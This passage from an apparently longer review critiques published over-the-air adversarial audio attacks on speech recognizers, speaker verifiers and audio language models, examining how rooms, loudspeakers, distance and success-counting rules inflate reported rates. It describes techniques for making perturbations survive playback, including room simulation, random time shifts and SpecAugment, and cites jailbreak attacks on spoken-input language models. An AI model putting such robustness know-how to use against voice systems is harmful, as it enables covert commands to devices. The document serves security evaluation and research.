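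Two of the paper's tables disagree about the robust attack. The table comparing four attacks in the office lists it at 99.95%, and the caption calls it the worst. The same table lists the psychoacoustic attack, which hides its disturbance under louder sounds and ignores the room, at 94.80%. But the table of results by distance gives 94.80% to the robust attack, and the running text gives 94.80% and 97.40% to the two attacks made with room responses. The office table almost certainly swaps the robust and psychoacoustic columns, and its caption repeats the error.

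The fairest summary of the loss is a rise in word error rate from about 31% in simulation to about 95% in the office, with each phrase weighted by the number of recordings for which the search found an example. Exact success in the office was zero with either weighting. The paper's simulated average of 36.54% is a plain mean of the four phrases, but its office average of 94.80% nearly matches the weighted mean of 94.81% and not the plain mean of 95.29%. The same 94.80% appears in the table that compares ways of generating room responses, although that table should cover only "Please open the door", for which the expected figure is 95.03%.

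The simulator correctly ranked three ways of supplying room responses, but it badly overestimated how well any of them would work in the office. With a fixed pool of 32 generated responses, the attack produced the exact phrase in 14% to 18% of simulated tests. A pool of 128 raised that to between 46% and 48%, and new responses at every step raised it to 86.16%. In the office, word error rates fell in the same order, from 100% to just under 100% to about 95%. A researcher could therefore have relied on the simulator to choose a method, but it would have misled a security team estimating the risk in that office.

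Ettenhofer and colleagues then tested whether they had prepared the attack for the wrong rooms. They made new examples of "Please open the door" for narrower ranges of reverberation time and played them to see which worked best, but did not measure the office's own reverberation time.

| Reverberation times used to make the examples | Word error rate, office |
|---|---|
| 0.4–0.8 seconds | 95.03% |
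| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 81.39% |
| 0.2–0.3 seconds | 86.65% |
| 0.3–0.4 seconds | 77.97% |
| 0.4–0.5 seconds | 74.82% |

Only the range from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds gave any exact transcripts. Each of 50 recordings was played ten times, and 42 of the 500 plays (8.40%) succeeded. Two recordings worked all ten times, while the other 48 succeeded in 22 of 480 plays, or less than 5%.

The paper concludes that the office's reverberation time probably lies in the best-performing range. That is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the attack's own success, and a direct measurement would have been easy. Narrowing the range could also help simply because the attack has to work in fewer rooms. That can't be the full explanation, though, because 0.2–0.3 seconds did worse than the wider range that contains it. The 95.03% for the range from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds is identical to the main result for the same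 phrase, so the main experiment may have used that range. If it did, part of the original gap came from preparing the attack mostly for rooms more reverberant than the office.

### Speaker recognizers and attacks that need only an error

Playback often reduces an attack's success much less when the recognizer identifies or verifies a speaker than when it transcribes speech. In AdvSV, three of the speaker recognizers, ECAPA, ResNet and XVector, accepted the impostor at least 98.7% of the time with every pairing of loudspeaker and phone. These examples had not been prepared for playback, and in speech recognition such examples usually fail as soon as they are played aloud. Each physical success rate in AdvSV is based on 4,368 recordings, all made in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. The loudspeakers cost from about $50 to $300 and the phones from $310 to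 $900.

The fourth recognizer, RawNet, accepted nearly all of the digital files but less than a third of the recordings. AdvSV 2.0 found the same split with different speech. The equipment, distance and attack algorithm were the same for all four recognizers, so no one could have used a digital success rate near 100% to predict which recognizer would reject most of the recordings.

An attack on speaker recognition can also lose nearly all its success if it isn't designed for playback. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) searched for single recordings that would each match the voices of many people, and simulated playback by adding noise and the responses of a loudspeaker, a microphone and a room. Adversarial recordings made without this simulation became almost useless when tested under it. When the search included the simulation, success was similar with and without playback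 effects. These tests were run in software, so they show only that the preparation worked against the effects it modelled. When Li, Shi and colleagues played their examples aloud, the attack lost roughly half its success, even though they had built in an estimated room response.

The 100% that Zhang and colleagues report covers only attackers and targets of the same sex, though their abstract doesn't mention this restriction. They attacked a login procedure that asks the user to read out a random text, then checks that the voice is live, that it belongs to the right person and that it has read the right words. The attacker read the text 1.7 metres from the microphone while a nearby laptop played the disturbance. Two men took turns as attacker and target, reading 15 new sentences, and the identity check accepted the attacker every time. A woman also attacked as each of the two men, but the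 table of physical results doesn't include those pairs.

The figure also covers only one of the login's three checks. The replay check passed only 67.7% of the team's physical examples, so the complete login would presumably have rejected about a third of them or more.

The experiment has good controls. The attacker's voice never passed as the target's, either alone or with random noise of the same peak amplitude. The baseline was the first stage of the team's search, which resembles an older method and succeeded 98.43% of the time with files and 80% when played over a loudspeaker. The final method succeeded 98.65% of the time with files and 100% when played, but this does not show that playback helped, because the file tests used 40 LibriSpeech speakers and a smaller permitted disturbance. Zhang and colleagues had also measured room responses in the meeting room, an advantage that an attacker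 elsewhere may lack.

The condition labeled "Real" in the *AS2T* results table is a software test that used 325 responses others had measured in real rooms, and no loudspeaker played the adversarial examples. The attack also had an easy goal, since it only had to make a recognizer with ten enrolled speakers name anyone but the right person. The plain attack, with the smallest disturbance in that experiment, succeeded 85.3% of the time in simulated rooms and 80.0% with the measured responses. When the researchers included simulated rooms in making the examples, the rates were 100.0% and 99.9%.

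So a well-prepared attack succeeded almost as often with measured responses as with computed ones. But measured responses account for only some of the differences between a simulator and a phone on a table.

The attack by Liao and colleagues, which only has to cause transcription errors, is the best evidence that this kind of attack can still work against a modern speech recognizer after real playback. Its word error rate after re-recording was more than ten times that of clean speech played the same way. The digital figure of 75.43% comes from 999 LibriSpeech recordings and the physical figure of 78.23% from 100 utterances by three other speakers, so the small rise doesn't show that playback made the attack stronger. But a large loss would have been visible despite the mismatch, at least in the one indoor setting they tried.

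### The loudspeaker and microphone

Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation failed because it left out the loudspeaker and the microphone. Their data support this only indirectly. More than 91% of plays failed even with the best-matching reverberation, so the simulation probably lacked something else, but the experiment does not identify what.

The AdvSV recordings better isolate the effect of the equipment. At 30 centimetres in a soundproof studio, the direct sound is much louder than the room's reflections, so most of the drop in attack success for RawNet must come from the loudspeaker and the phone. To reduce that drop, Wang and colleagues used a neural replay simulator, which members of the team had introduced in an earlier paper. This network, trained on 9,000 pairs of clean and replayed recordings, predicts how clean speech will sound after a particular loudspeaker plays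 it and a particular phone records it. When searching for a disturbance, they ran each candidate through the simulator to check it.

In real playback, the resulting examples raised RawNet's acceptance rate from 33.5% to 66.9%. The new rate ranged from 40.4% to 83.8% across the nine pairings of equipment. For examples made on other recognizers and played to ECAPA, the average rose from 57.8% to 75.8%. For similar examples played to RawNet, it rose only from 79.5% to 80.8%, and the rate fell on three of the nine pairings.

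This supports the idea that leaving out the equipment's effects matters, but some of the gain may have come from a longer search rather than from the model of the equipment. The ordinary search stops as soon as the file reaches the recognizer's threshold. The search with the simulator stops only when the simulated recording reaches it, so it will usually run longer and may make the disturbance stronger. Wang and colleagues do not compare the two searches at an equal number of steps.

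The two AdvSV papers explain RawNet's weakness differently. In 2023 the team said that the attack algorithm needed more steps against RawNet than it had been run for. In 2025 they pointed to RawNet's features, which it learns directly from the waveform, while the other three recognizers start from the usual fixed summary of energy across frequencies. That summary discards fine detail, so a disturbance has to change coarser properties of the sound to have any effect, and coarser changes should survive a loudspeaker better.

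In AdvSV 2.0, examples made on RawNet fooled it 100% of the time as files but only 33.5% of the time after playback. Examples made on the other three recognizers together, without using RawNet, fooled it 88.9% of the time as files and 79.5% after playback. RawNet is therefore not hard to fool through a loudspeaker, but changes found by a search using RawNet alone often stop working after playback. Both explanations fit this result, because a search over three recognizers has to find coarser changes and also runs longer.

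*AS2T* concludes that equipment distortion is minor, because measured responses, which include the equipment, harmed the plain attack only slightly more than simulated responses, which leave it out. But the simulated rooms were up to 50 metres long, with the loudspeaker as much as 59.5 metres from the microphone. Where the paper lists distances for the measured responses, they run from 0.5 to 10.2 metres. These easier distances could have hidden a loss from the equipment, much of which was good (studio loudspeakers and measurement microphones). The conclusion may still be right for ECAPA, the recognizer that *AS2T* attacked in its file tests and apparently here too, since ECAPA is one of the three that lost nothing in the AdvSV studio, but it would not extend to RawNet.

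The most direct test of equipment effects for speech recognition is the one that Alexey Protopopov ran for *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. He made one example with every simulated effect included and others that each left out one effect. He played each example ten times through a small portable loudspeaker to a laptop's microphone and counted only a perfect transcript as a success.

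| Simulated effects included | Exact transcripts | Word error rate | Phoneme error rate | Hours to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 9% | 3% | 11.5 |
| All except frequency response | 20% | 20% | 6% | 8.2 |
| All except time shifts | 10% | 24% | 10% | 5.0 |
| All except rooms | 0% | 87% | 91% | 1.1 |

Leaving out the frequency response halved exact success, but only from four plays to two, with a single file in each setting. The filter was also a poor stand-in for a loudspeaker because it passed everything from 50 to 8,000 hertz. Wav2Vec2, the recognizer, works on audio with 16,000 samples per second, which cannot contain anything above 8,000 hertz, so the filter removed little except sound below 50 hertz. This experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how much a realistic equipment model would help. Yakura and Sakuma's finding that no attack worked without a frequency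 limit is better evidence, though older.

Liao and colleagues tested a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, as a possible defence against several attacks on Whisper-small. Muting Whisper, a short sound that makes Whisper transcribe nothing, caused a word error rate of 99.52% without the filter and 7.52% with it, barely above the 6.45% for filtered clean speech. The error rate for their own attack fell only from 75.43% to 68.39%. That attack changes a learned representation of the speech and rebuilds the sound from it, so the disturbance resembles speech and occupies the same frequencies. A digital filter is not a loudspeaker, but cheap equipment also weakens some frequencies much more than others, so an attack that depends on a narrow band is likely to be less effective when played through it.

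### Reverberation, timing and loudness

Simulating rooms made the largest difference in Protopopov's table. Without it, about nine in ten speech sounds came out wrong. He used more than 700 simulated rooms at once, each a box containing a smaller box for a sofa, with one wall treated as a curtain. The search tightened its limit on audibility only after the disturbance had produced the target in every room. The attack therefore succeeded in all the simulated rooms, but outside the simulator it produced the exact transcript in four out of ten plays.

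Search time is a confounding factor in Protopopov's table, because the version without rooms took about a tenth as long to make as the full version. An earlier version of the full attack, made in one hour with no limit on audibility, had a phoneme error rate of 13% and no exact transcripts. Protopopov was surprised that making the disturbance harder to hear also made it work better. A likely reason is that the tighter limit forced the search to run for many more steps in all of the rooms. But search time can't explain most of the difference between the full version and the version without rooms, because the one-hour version took about as long to make as the version without rooms and still did far better.

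It is less clear that researchers should match the simulated rooms to the real one. Matching helped considerably for Ettenhofer and colleagues, but Schönherr and colleagues found that examples adapted to their laboratory did worse there than examples made for random rooms. The recognizers, equipment and rooms all differed, so neither result refutes the other. An attack can become too dependent on a measured response, which is exact for one position, whereas a narrow range of reverberation times still lets room sizes and positions vary. This difference could explain the two findings, but nobody has tested it directly.

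Sadasivan and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, without simulating room responses. Their targeted sounds worked as files in all 12 combinations of target phrase, length and permitted amplitude. To prepare sounds for playback, they moved a random portion from the beginning to the end, added noise, and applied SpecAugment, which blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency. They report that attacks prepared this way work through the air, so explicit room simulation may be unnecessary in some set-ups. Random gaps in the spectrum may partly substitute for it, since echoes also cancel some frequencies, while strengthening others.

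Timing errors make attacks less successful, but they cannot explain the failure in the office, because Ettenhofer and colleagues had already included random shifts. In Protopopov's experiment, removing the shifts reduced exact successes from four plays to one. The effect was clearer in the versions made without a limit on audibility, where the phoneme error rate rose from 13% to 55%. Adding random shifts is a known step, so a recent attack that fails because of timing errors has left out something that takes very little computation compared with simulating hundreds of rooms.

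The office results count against the remaining general explanation, that the disturbance is too quiet to survive outside the simulator. Ettenhofer and colleagues also tested a combined attack, which used room responses and hid its disturbance under louder sounds. For "Please open the door", its signal-to-noise ratio was 5.36 decibels, against 14.76 for the robust attack, so its disturbance had almost nine times as much energy relative to the speech. The combined attack did better than the robust attack in the simulator, with a word error rate of 2.85%, but slightly worse in the office over all four phrases.

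*AS2T* allows a cleaner comparison, though only in software. Allowing a louder disturbance helped the plain attack, but preparing the attack for the specific effect helped more. Raising the permitted amplitude almost fourfold, or more than 11 decibels, increased the plain attack's success with measured responses from 80.0% to 95.1%. Including simulated rooms in the search increased it to 99.9% without raising the permitted amplitude. When white noise was 10 decibels quieter than the adversarial voice, the plain attack with the smallest disturbance succeeded 7.5% of the time, while an attack prepared with noise under the same limit succeeded 99.9% of the time.

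### What predicts a small or a large loss

The best guide to how much success an attack loses outside the simulator is the outcome it must produce. If a vocabulary has 10,000 words, there are $10^{16}$ possible four-word transcripts, and an exact-match rule accepts only one of them, so a single damaged word makes the attack fail. When an attack in *AS2T* needs any wrong name among ten enrolled speakers, nine of the ten possible answers are successes. Speaker verification has only two outcomes, and the attack needs to keep a score on one side of a threshold.

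Some of the apparent acoustic loss therefore comes from the scoring rule. Protopopov's best example got 91% of words right after playback but still failed in six plays out of ten. His one-hour version got 87% of speech sounds right but never succeeded. If the rule had accepted close transcripts, the measured loss for the same recordings would have been much smaller.

An attack can lose most of its effect even when its goal is permissive. RawNet gives the same two answers as the recognizers on which attacks lost no success, but most of its apparent vulnerability disappeared. An attack that mutes Whisper doesn't have to produce a particular sentence, yet a simple filter removed nearly all of its effect. When any error counts as success, random noise can also produce some of the measured effect. In Sadasivan and colleagues' file tests with the smaller permitted amplitude, adversarial noise gave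 Qwen2-Audio a word error rate of 28%, while random noise of comparable strength gave 21%. Much of the measured effect could therefore remain even if a loudspeaker removed all the adversarial structure from such a sound.

For attacks on a score, the margin probably matters as well. Suppose that a file gives a similarity score $s$, the threshold is $\tau$, and playback lowers the score by $d$. The attack then survives if

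$$s - d \ge \tau, \quad\text{or}\quad s - \tau \ge d .$$

A digital test records only whether $s$ has reached $\tau$. A file that barely reaches $\tau$ counts as a success just like one that exceeds it by a wide margin, but a slight drop in the score would make only the first file fail. The AdvSV 2.0 algorithm stops at the threshold, whereas the search by Zhang and colleagues has a setting that sets the target score above it. Publishing the distribution of margins along with the success rate would make digital tests of speaker recognizers more informative without requiring new recordings.

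Loudness is a weaker predictor of lost success than the attack's goal or preparation. Loudness is also hard to compare across experiments, because the limit researchers set in software is not the level at the microphone. Zhang and colleagues played the disturbance and the voice through separate devices, so the laptop's volume control helped determine the ratio between them. They report no signal-to-noise ratio for their physical tests.

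Even near-perfect success in simulation is weak evidence that an attack will make a speech recognizer output an exact phrase when played over a real loudspeaker. The two direct comparisons ended at 0% and 40%, and the 40% comes from ten plays of one file. For speaker verification, estimating the loss requires knowing which recognizer is the target and how it processes sound, because identical equipment produced both no loss and a loss of more than 60 percentage points. Attacks that only need to cause an error have the smallest recorded losses, but this finding rests on two comparisons, of which one involved no playback and the other used different recordings before and after.

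## How far do the chosen room, loudspeaker and distance decide the result?

Changing only the loudspeaker shifted a published success rate by 36 percentage points. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid spoken commands in songs so that Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit, would transcribe them. They played the songs in a 16 by 8 metre meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 6S 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker, and then gave the recordings to Kaldi.

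| Hidden command | Portable loudspeaker (JBL) | Laptop (ASUS) | Broadcast loudspeaker (SENMATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a nine-digit number | 96% | 60% | 70% |
| Make a credit card payment | 90% | 82% | 72% |

The paper's introduction gives the attack's success rate as 96%, which is the best of these six results. Their unweighted average is 78%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the JBL did best because it sounded better, but sound quality can't explain the other results, because the laptop was the worst loudspeaker for one command and did better than the broadcast equipment for the other. How well the attack works over a given loudspeaker therefore depends partly on the command.

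For file tests, the paper defines the success rate as the share of the command's words that Kaldi transcribed correctly, and it gives no other definition for playback. If the same definition applies, 60% means about seven of the first command's twelve words, and Kaldi may never have transcribed the whole phone number from the laptop's playback. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how well Kaldi transcribed an ordinary spoken command through each loudspeaker, so the laptop's rate could be low because it blurs all speech.

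They first built a noise model from recordings made with their own loudspeaker and receiver, but expected examples made with it to work only on those devices. They therefore used random noise instead, and describe the result as robust enough for different loudspeakers and receivers. Schönherr and colleagues disagree, writing that the attack depends heavily on the devices because its settings have to be adjusted for them. The gaps of 18 and 36 points between the best and worst loudspeaker give this criticism some support.

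### Nine pairs of devices in a silent room

AdvSV 2.0, the 2025 dataset of attacks on speaker verification, allows a much more systematic comparison because Wang and colleagues used the same soundproof studio, 0.3-metre distance and angle for all nine pairings of loudspeaker and phone. The table gives the success rates for examples that they made using the recognizer RawNet and played back to the same recognizer.

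| Loudspeaker | iOS phone (about $900) | Android phone (about $750) | Android phone (about $310) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $300 | 39.2% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| About $90 | 48.3% | 28.6% | 38.9% |
| About $50 | 34.1% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

The attack's success rate ranged from 22% to 48% across the phone and loudspeaker pairs, so a laboratory with only one pair could have reported either figure. The dataset's sample counts imply 5,669 recordings for each pair, so chance explains very little of the difference. The phone mattered more than the loudspeaker, with average success rates ranging from 26% to 41% across phones and from 31% to 39% across loudspeakers. Price was a poor predictor of the success rate. The attack succeeded more often on the cheaper Android phone than on the more expensive one with every loudspeaker, and more often through the $90 loudspeaker than through the $300 one with every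 phone.

Attacks on the recognizer ECAPA kept nearly all their success after playback, so the choice of pair hardly affected them. When the team attacked RawNet with examples made on the other three recognizers, the rates ran from 70.9% to 84.7%, about half the spread in the table. Nobody can therefore measure a phone's effect once and subtract it from later results.

This matters for simulators that treat all equipment alike, such as the one in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, where Alexey Protopopov calls the frequency responses of most commercial devices "not too dissimilar". That assumption would do little harm with ECAPA. But Wav2Vec2, the recognizer he attacked, learns its features from the waveform, as RawNet does, so its sensitivity to equipment may be closer to RawNet's than to ECAPA's.

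Wang and colleagues chose the studio to keep out environmental noise and concentrate on the attack algorithm, the loudspeaker and the microphone, which already gave them a large number of combinations. Since outside noise and the room can't explain a difference between two columns of the table, it must come from the phones or from something that changed along with them. Their description of the set-up gives no playback volume, and a small difference in level or placement between phones could account for part of the gap.

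The controlled setup also excludes most of the conditions an attack would face in a home, such as strong echoes, other people talking, or a phone across the room or facing away. The dataset holds about 742 hours of played-back audio, all from one room and one distance. That is plenty for comparing devices or training a detector of replayed attacks, but it is of very little use for estimating how often ECAPA would accept an impostor at three metres in a kitchen.

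### One laboratory, three reverberation times

Schönherr and colleagues varied the room in *Imperio*, their attack on Kaldi. For each condition they made 20 examples, removed the badly clipped ones and played the rest five times each, counting only exact transcripts as successes. They still report the results out of 20, so a removed example apparently lowers the success count but does not affect the average word error rate.

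Their laboratory has adjustable acoustics, so they could change the reverberation time while keeping the loudspeaker and microphone about 3 metres apart. They tested the attack with short, medium and long simulated room responses. Each cell gives the number of successful examples, then the word error rate against the target.

| Reverberation time | Short response (512 samples) | Medium response (1,024) | Long response (8,192) |
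|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20; 42.2% | 5 of 20; 34.9% | 2 of 20; 33.3% |
| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20; 68.9% | 2 of 20; 56.4% | 2 of 20; 42.0% |
| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20; 91.6% | 0 of 20; 88.0% | 2 of 20; 68.7% |

Adding less than a quarter of a second of reverberation reduced the short version's successes from five to none. The long version's successes stayed at two throughout, although its word error rate doubled. Its disturbance was also louder than the short version's.

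The short version would look better on exact successes if a paper reported only the first row, and the long version would look better if it reported only the last. The first ranking is shaky because, with 20 examples each, a gap at least as large as five against two would occur about 40% of the time even if the two versions were equally good.

### Three more rooms

The team then tested the long version in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, both with a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone and with the path blocked. The distances below follow from the coordinates in the paper's appendix.

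| Room | Floor area | Reverberation time | Clear path | Blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room | 77 m² | 0.80 seconds | 2 of 20; 40.0%; at 2.9 m | 0 of 20; 71.3%; at 1.9 m |
| Meeting room | 38 m² | 0.74 seconds | 1 of 20; 55.3%; at 1.9 m | 0 of 20; 62.0%; at 1.4 m |
| Office | 31 m² | 0.64 seconds | 1 of 20; 74.0%; at 3.7 m | 1 of 20; 82.7%; at 4.3 m |

With a clear path, the most reverberant room gave the lowest word error rate, the reverse of the pattern in the laboratory. Schönherr and colleagues call this surprising. With the loudspeaker about 3 metres away in both rooms, the same version of the attack had a word error rate of 68.7% in the laboratory (reverberation time 0.65 seconds) and 40.0% in the lecture room (0.80 seconds).

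Reverberation time alone doesn't determine the result. It doesn't measure how loud the echoes are compared with the direct sound. In a larger room the echoes usually start out weaker, which may have helped in the lecture room. But the three rooms also differed in distance and furniture, and three rooms are too few to separate those effects.

The blocked tests changed the loudspeaker's distance from the microphone as well as the path between them. In the lecture and meeting rooms, the team put the loudspeaker on the floor under a table, which brought it closer to the microphone. In the office, they put it outside an open door, which took it farther away. The word error rate in the lecture room rose by 31 points even though the loudspeaker was a metre closer, so the table or the position on the floor must have caused the increase. The test outside the office had the worst word error rate of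 the six but produced the only exact success with a blocked path.

Schönherr and colleagues conclude that one version of an example is enough to cover a wide range of rooms. Success rates of 5% to 10% seem weak support for this, but they argue that an attacker needs only one example that works, and can make many and keep the most robust. That argument depends on whether the same examples succeeded in different rooms, which the tables don't show. If the two examples that worked in the lecture room were different from the one that worked in the meeting room, the attacker could not have known beforehand which to keep.

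### Does it help to know the room?

To test whether an attack does better in the room it was built for, Schönherr and colleagues compared a generic version with an adapted one in the laboratory. For the generic version, the simulator sampled rooms with walls of 2 to 15 metres and reverberation times of up to 1 second. For the adapted version, it sampled rooms of roughly the laboratory's size, with reverberation times of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and the team used a response measured in the laboratory to check whether each example was finished. Both versions used the short response.

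| Original audio | Generic version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 5 of 20; 42.2% | 2 of 20; 65.0% |
| Music | 1 of 20; 61.1% | 2 of 20; 63.2% |
| Birdsong | 0 of 20; 71.7% | 2 of 20; 84.5% |

The generic and adapted versions each had six exact successes out of 60, so they tied by the paper's own exact-match rule. The paper says that the generic version "clearly outperforms" the adapted one because the generic version had lower word error rates for all three kinds of audio. Even a tie is unexpected, since the adapted version used measurements of the room.

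The search used the measured response only to decide when to stop, not to calculate its changes, which makes it less likely that the adapted examples fitted that response too closely. The problem may instead be that the search stopped too early. It ends as soon as an example passes its check, and simulated rooms that resemble the laboratory probably let examples pass sooner and by a smaller margin. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't say how many steps each version took. The adapted rooms also didn't fully match the laboratory, since they were all 3 to 5 metres high and its ceiling is at about 2.8 metres.

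Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite in their office, but the two teams meant different things by matching. Schönherr and colleagues fixed a range 0.4 seconds wide in advance. Ettenhofer and colleagues played examples from five ranges in the same office where they measured the improvement, and picked the best range, which was 0.1 seconds wide. One of the five had to do best, so part of the improvement may come from choosing the range after seeing the results.

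A better test would first measure the room's reverberation time, then give the matched and generic versions the same number of search steps and play both in that room. For now, readers can't assume that a result from a "matched" room is either the best case or the worst.

### Distance, and what else a paper holds fixed

Distance has no consistent effect across these experiments. Schönherr and colleagues moved the microphone from 1 to 6 metres away, with the laboratory at its shortest reverberation time. Errors generally increased, but for examples made without limits on audibility they fell at some of the longer distances. Ettenhofer and colleagues' average word error rate rose from about 95% at half a metre to 97.6% at 2 metres and 99.0% at 3 metres, but it started so high that distance could make little difference.

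*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes an attack on speech-driven language models that uses sound near the upper limit of hearing. One of its two scores fell from 0.780 at 1 metre to 0.760 at 4 metres, and the other stayed near 0.73. Attacks that hide a disturbance in speech work very differently, so we can't assume that distance affects them as little.

The same paper lists an office, a restaurant, a park and a street as its four acoustic environments. The researchers created them by playing recordings of each place through a second loudspeaker next to the test. This is a reasonable way to test background noise at a known level, but the attack sound was always played in the test room and had that room's echoes. A table headed "restaurant" or "street" can easily lead readers to think the attack was tested in those places.

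Other recent papers vary much less, or average over what they vary:

- *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025) tests spoken attacks on language models in one quiet room of about 20 square metres, with one phone playing to one laptop at 1.5 metres. It calls these conditions realistic and describes the systems as highly vulnerable under them.
- *AudioJailbreak* (2025) uses one smart speaker and one iPhone 2 metres apart for its main playback test, and adds results at 1, 2 and 3 metres for eight models.
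- *Piggybacking on Perception* varies both distance and angle and repeats each configuration in its angle test 20 times. Its graph of success against distance shows the average over several models and attack methods, with a band from the lowest to the highest. The average shows the trend, but someone who wants to know how one attack fares against one model at 3 metres can't read it off the line.

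All three are still more informative than a bare "over-the-air success rate", because a reader can see what stayed fixed. But a reader can't estimate from any of them how much results vary between rooms. In *Imperio*, the word error rate differed by 34 points between the lecture room and the office.

### When ordinary speech fails too

A low success rate may reflect the set-up more than the attack. In *BarrierBypass*, Walker, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with undisguised commands. They played a wake word followed by "disarm", in six human and six synthetic voices, to an Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini on the other side of a door, window or wall. They had first confirmed that the devices recognized all twelve recordings every time in a quiet setting with no barrier.

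The team then tried every voice at three volumes and ten combinations of barrier and distance, ten times on each device. Their tables add up to 827 successful commands in 7,200 attempts, or about 11%. No command succeeded at the lowest volume, that of normal conversation. The 11% depends on which volumes and positions the team chose to include, so it isn't an estimate of real-world risk, but it does show how often clear speech can fail in a test of this kind.

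The abstract reads very differently, with success rates of 80% to 100%. Those figures belong to the best voice for each situation. For commands played at the highest volume through an interior door, the best voice and the average of all twelve compare as follows:

| Device's distance behind the door | Echo Dot, average voice | Echo Dot, best voice | Home Mini, average voice | Home Mini, best voice |
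|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres | 86% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 metre | 49% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 2 metres | 36% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| 4 metres | 14% | 80% | 11% | 80% |

Walker and colleagues defend the choice by saying that an attacker could test several voices in advance and use the best one. That is fair for a worst case, although the attacker would need a similar device and barrier to practise on. The abstract also gives 100% for commands to the Echo Dot through a window, but the best voice in the table reached 90%.

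Suppose a team plays a hidden command to the Home Mini from the far side of the door, 4 metres away, and the device does not respond. Nine of the twelve plain voices never succeeded from there either, even at the highest volume, so the device would probably not have responded to its owner. The failure is therefore no evidence that the device resists adversarial examples.

The clean-speech control therefore has to use more than one voice, at the same level and position as the attack. With the Echo Dot 1 metre behind the door, three synthetic voices worked all ten times and four of the twelve voices never worked. A single recording could have made the position look either easy or impossible.

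A partial success is also hard to interpret without the control, and Schönherr and colleagues give no figure for ordinary speech in their three rooms. The 74% word error rate in the office may therefore reflect a fragile attack, or a room and loudspeaker through which Kaldi would have transcribed anyone's speech poorly.

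## How many trials stand behind a success rate, and what counts as a success?

The same playback results can give a success rate of 100%, 66% or much less, depending on whether a paper counts commands, adversarial examples or plays. A command is the text the attacker wants the recognizer to return, such as "turn on the light". An adversarial example is one audio file made to produce that command, and a play is a single playback of that file to the recognizer.

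*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that every command succeeded against commercial voice-controlled devices, but on average only 6.6 of the ten examples made for each command worked. The researchers played each example up to three times and counted a command as successful if at least one of its examples worked, so each command had up to 30 chances. If all the examples were equally good, a 66% chance of success within three plays would mean that an attacker who picked one file and played it once would succeed about 30% of the time. The 100% rate applies to an attacker who has ten files and time to play each of them up to three times.

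### How one paper counted

*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to trace a headline success rate back to its trials. The attack, also called ALIF, distorts computer-generated speech so that people find it hard to understand but the recognizer still returns the command. The team tested it with ten commands and two everyday sentences on the speech-to-text services of Amazon, Microsoft (Azure), iFLYTEK and Tencent.

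For each target, the software ran a search with 20 candidates over ten rounds, querying the service with and without added noise. It kept the most distorted candidate that the service transcribed correctly both times. The researchers then played that candidate in a bedroom, with the loudspeaker 15 centimetres from the microphone, and recorded it three times. They counted it as a success if the service returned the target for at least one recording. They repeated this with 14 settings for the distortion and the added noise.

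| Service | Successes as files, average out of 12 | Successes after playback, average out of 12 | Share of working files that survived playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10.1 | 8.1 | 80% |
| Azure | 6.9 | 5.7 | 83% |
| iFLYTEK | 6.6 | 6.0 | 91% |
| Tencent | 9.3 | 6.2 | 67% |

The 12 targets include those for which the search found no working file, so iFLYTEK and Tencent have almost the same success rate for different reasons. The search often found no file for iFLYTEK, but most of the files it did find still worked when played in the bedroom. It usually found a file for Tencent, but a third of those files failed in the bedroom.

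The paper's conclusion gives an average success rate of 81.3% on the four services, which is the result for the best of the 14 settings (39 successes out of 48). Neither the abstract nor the conclusion leads with the average over all settings, which is 54%. The worst setting reached 40%. The best result probably isn't just luck, since the second-best setting (77%) used the same distortion with less added noise.

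However, that distortion omits a step that weakens low frequencies, and in the team's listening test this step obscured the speech more than either of the other two ways of blurring it. The main test of whether people could understand the audio used a different setting, at which only 51% of targets survived playback, so the 81% can't be combined with the poor intelligibility measured there.

The success rule also checks only the recognizer's output. An adversarial example is supposed to sound like something else to people, but the five native English speakers in the listening test had a word error rate of 55%, so they probably understood about half the words. Several of the paper's peer reviewers found the samples easy to understand. If a listener can understand the command, the test shows mainly that a recognizer can transcribe distorted speech.

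For voice assistants, Cheng and colleagues allowed ten plays of each example instead of three. They report success rates of 80% on an Amazon Echo Dot (8 of 10 commands) and 58% on Microsoft's Cortana (7 of 12 targets). These are again the best results; the averages over the 14 settings are 51% and 45%. They compare their best rates with an average of 50% for NI-Occam, an earlier attack, but don't say how many plays NI-Occam was allowed.

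### Seven examples per cell

The team also varied the loudspeaker, room and distance, using seven examples for each assistant, apparently those that had already worked as files. With the same loudspeaker, room and distance as in the main test, 6 of 7 examples worked on the Echo, compared with 6 of 10 in the main test, and 7 of 7 worked on Cortana, compared with 7 of 12. The Echo's success rate rose from 60% to 86% although no additional command worked.

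Adding up three loudspeakers and two assistants gives 42 results for each room and distance:

| Distance | Bedroom | Meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 34 (81%) | 27 (64%) |
| 30 cm | 26 (62%) | 26 (62%) |
| 50 cm | 24 (57%) | 24 (57%) |
| 1 m | 25 (60%) | 11 (26%) |
| 2 m | 18 (43%) | 7 (17%) |

Cheng and colleagues write that the attack still succeeds more than half the time at 2 metres. That refers to Cortana, which responded to 4 of 7 examples played through one loudspeaker in the bedroom. The Echo responded to 1 of 7 in the same position, and neither assistant responded to any in the meeting room.

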